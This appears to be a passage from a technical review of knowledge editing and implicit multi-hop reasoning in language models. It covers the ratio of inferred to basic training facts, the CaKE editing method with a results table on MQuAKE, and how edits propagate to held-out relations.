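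The "dax" experiment gave the model 80 worked examples of one kind of consequence. How many a model needs seems to depend on how many facts it has to learn. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on invented facts with 200 relations. Some training examples were basic facts, and others were inferred facts that follow from two basic ones. Their key measure is

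$$\phi = \frac{\text{number of inferred facts in training}}{\text{number of basic facts in training}}$$

Suppose the training data covers 100 people, each of whom has a spouse with a known birthplace. That gives 100 marriages and 100 birthplaces, or 200 basic facts, and 100 inferred facts about where someone's spouse was born, so φ = 100/200 = 0.5. Suppose instead that each of the 100 people has ten different relations to others in the group, such as teacher, neighbor and employer. There are then 1,000 basic facts, and each leads to a person who also has ten relations, which gives 10,000 two-step combinations. Training on 6,000 of these makes φ = 6 and leaves 4,000 for testing.

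A model needs little extra capacity to memorize the inferred facts at a ratio of 0.5, but at a ratio of 6, memorizing them takes far more capacity than learning one general way to combine facts. Even then, the model learns the general method only after training continues long past the point where it has fitted its training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold in Wang and colleagues' experiments at a ratio of about 5.4. Zhang and colleagues' own symbolic transformer could use only some facts as second steps.

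A high ratio didn't make every fact usable in inference. Wang and colleagues taught the model 5% of the basic facts only individually, never as part of an inferred fact, and it failed to chain them together. The conference version, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, reports that the model could compare two such facts. According to The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning*, the model also learned to chain them, though more slowly, when several layers shared weights. Shared weights make a stored fact available at both steps, so this result supports the idea that ordinary transformers need two copies of it.

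Real data usually has a low ratio. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) calculated about 0.5 for 2WikiMultihopQA and added generated facts to raise it to 6.25. It reports accuracy of up to 95 to 100% on that benchmark with this kind of augmentation. Zhang and colleagues note that the model still failed when neither fact had appeared in a training combination.

Abramov and colleagues also define the ratio separately for each relation, which matters for held-out relations. If training includes 600 inferred facts for 100 birthplaces and none for 100 religions, the overall ratio is 3, but the ratio for religion is 0.

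The ratio may also explain the failure with Russ and Hay. Balesni and colleagues trained on 450 inferred facts and 1,386 basic ones, a ratio of 0.32. They acknowledge that this may have been too low, so their result doesn't prove that a model can never combine two fine-tuned facts. But their models combined new facts with old ones without any worked consequences in fine-tuning, presumably because pretraining had supplied practice at combining facts. A high ratio during fine-tuning therefore isn't always necessary.

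### How CaKE turns a diagnosis into training data

CaKE, the method that Yao and colleagues introduced alongside their study of layers, tries to supply this practice for each edit. Suppose the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan instead of Switzerland. CaKE fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on paraphrases of the new fact and on two kinds of exercise:

- **The new fact as the last step.** The prompt gives three people clothes of different colors and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to work out who that is before it can recall Japan, which should push the new fact into later layers.
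- **The new fact as an earlier step.** The prompt says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page mentions the person's country of citizenship. The model has to recall Japan and then use it to find the page.

The colors and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises don't give away answers to the test questions. A language model writes the exercises from templates for each relation. Generating the text for all the experiments took 10 million tokens and cost about $20.

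In the results below on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, "single steps" is accuracy on the individual facts in each chain, and IFMET is an editor that modifies both early and late layers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, single steps | Llama-3-8B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, single steps | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| IFMET | 81.9% | 23.2% | 83.7% | 25.7% |
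| LoRA | 66.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

CaKE's multi-hop score is more than double that of every other method. IFMET's low scores suggest that editing both early and late layers isn't enough without training the model to use the fact.

However, the LoRA baseline often failed to learn the facts, especially on Qwen, so part of CaKE's lead comes from better recall. The comparison is fairer on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where both methods reached about 93% accuracy on the single steps. On multi-hop questions, CaKE scored 65.4% and LoRA scored 53.2%, a gain of 12 points instead of 30 or more.

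Yao and colleagues report improvements wherever the edit falls in the chain, but Shi found no consistent improvement on non-verbatim questions. The page-number exercise may explain why, because it gives the second fact in the prompt. This trains the model to match "Japan" to a nearby sentence rather than to look up a stored fact about Japan, such as its capital. This is a guess, and testing it would require exercises that use stored facts without revealing the test answers.

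### Which explanation fits the results on new relations?

PropMEND's recovered share roughly halves on new relations. Neither the order of layers nor the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts predicts this drop. PropMEND edits the same layers whether or not the relations are new. In both cases, the edit supplies the first fact, and the model already knows the second and can recall it about equally well.

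The familiar and new relations differ in training coverage, since PropMEND's hypernetwork trained on many worked consequences for the familiar relations and none for the new ones. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea that coverage matters. It proves, for a very simple model, that fine-tuning can make stored facts accessible without revisiting each one, but only if the examples cover enough of the ways in which pretraining expressed the relations. The theorem concerns recalling single facts, so applying it to propagation is an extrapolation.

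The link between practice and PropMEND's drop is also an inference. Memorized answers would produce the same drop, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary the number of worked consequences per relation. An experiment could vary it by giving some relations ten examples and others a thousand, keeping the total fixed, and then testing relations that had none.

Practice during editor training can't be the whole explanation either, because PropMEND still gained on new relations and Shi's method needs no multi-hop training. The most likely reason is that pretraining has already taught models to use common relations, as Feng and colleagues propose. If so, transfer to a held-out relation should depend partly on how the model learned that relation in pretraining.

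In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found that fine-tuning generalizes much better for some relations than for others, even when models can recall them all. They replaced the answers to a known relation with arbitrary labels, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab" and for every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some places, such as Paris, and tested it on others, such as Munich. Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, success correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal vectors. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall and three other factors.

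This test measures whether a model can pick up a hidden rule from examples, which isn't the same as working out what an edit entails. If the same property matters for edits, it could help predict which held-out relations an editor will handle well, but PropMEND's seven held-out relations are too few to check this.

Some failures have other causes. The reversal curse involves only one fact, and edits can damage related facts whose keys are similar. Small models may also be poor at two-hop questions in general. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, and tested them on simple two-hop questions about birth years, with every necessary fact in the prompt. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better than guessing, scoring about 50% where guessing would give 33%, and they lost most of that advantage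 when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Qwen3-8B, which trained on far more text, answered most of Zheng and colleagues' two-hop questions when the prompt supplied the first fact, so the amount of pretraining may matter as much as the number of parameters.
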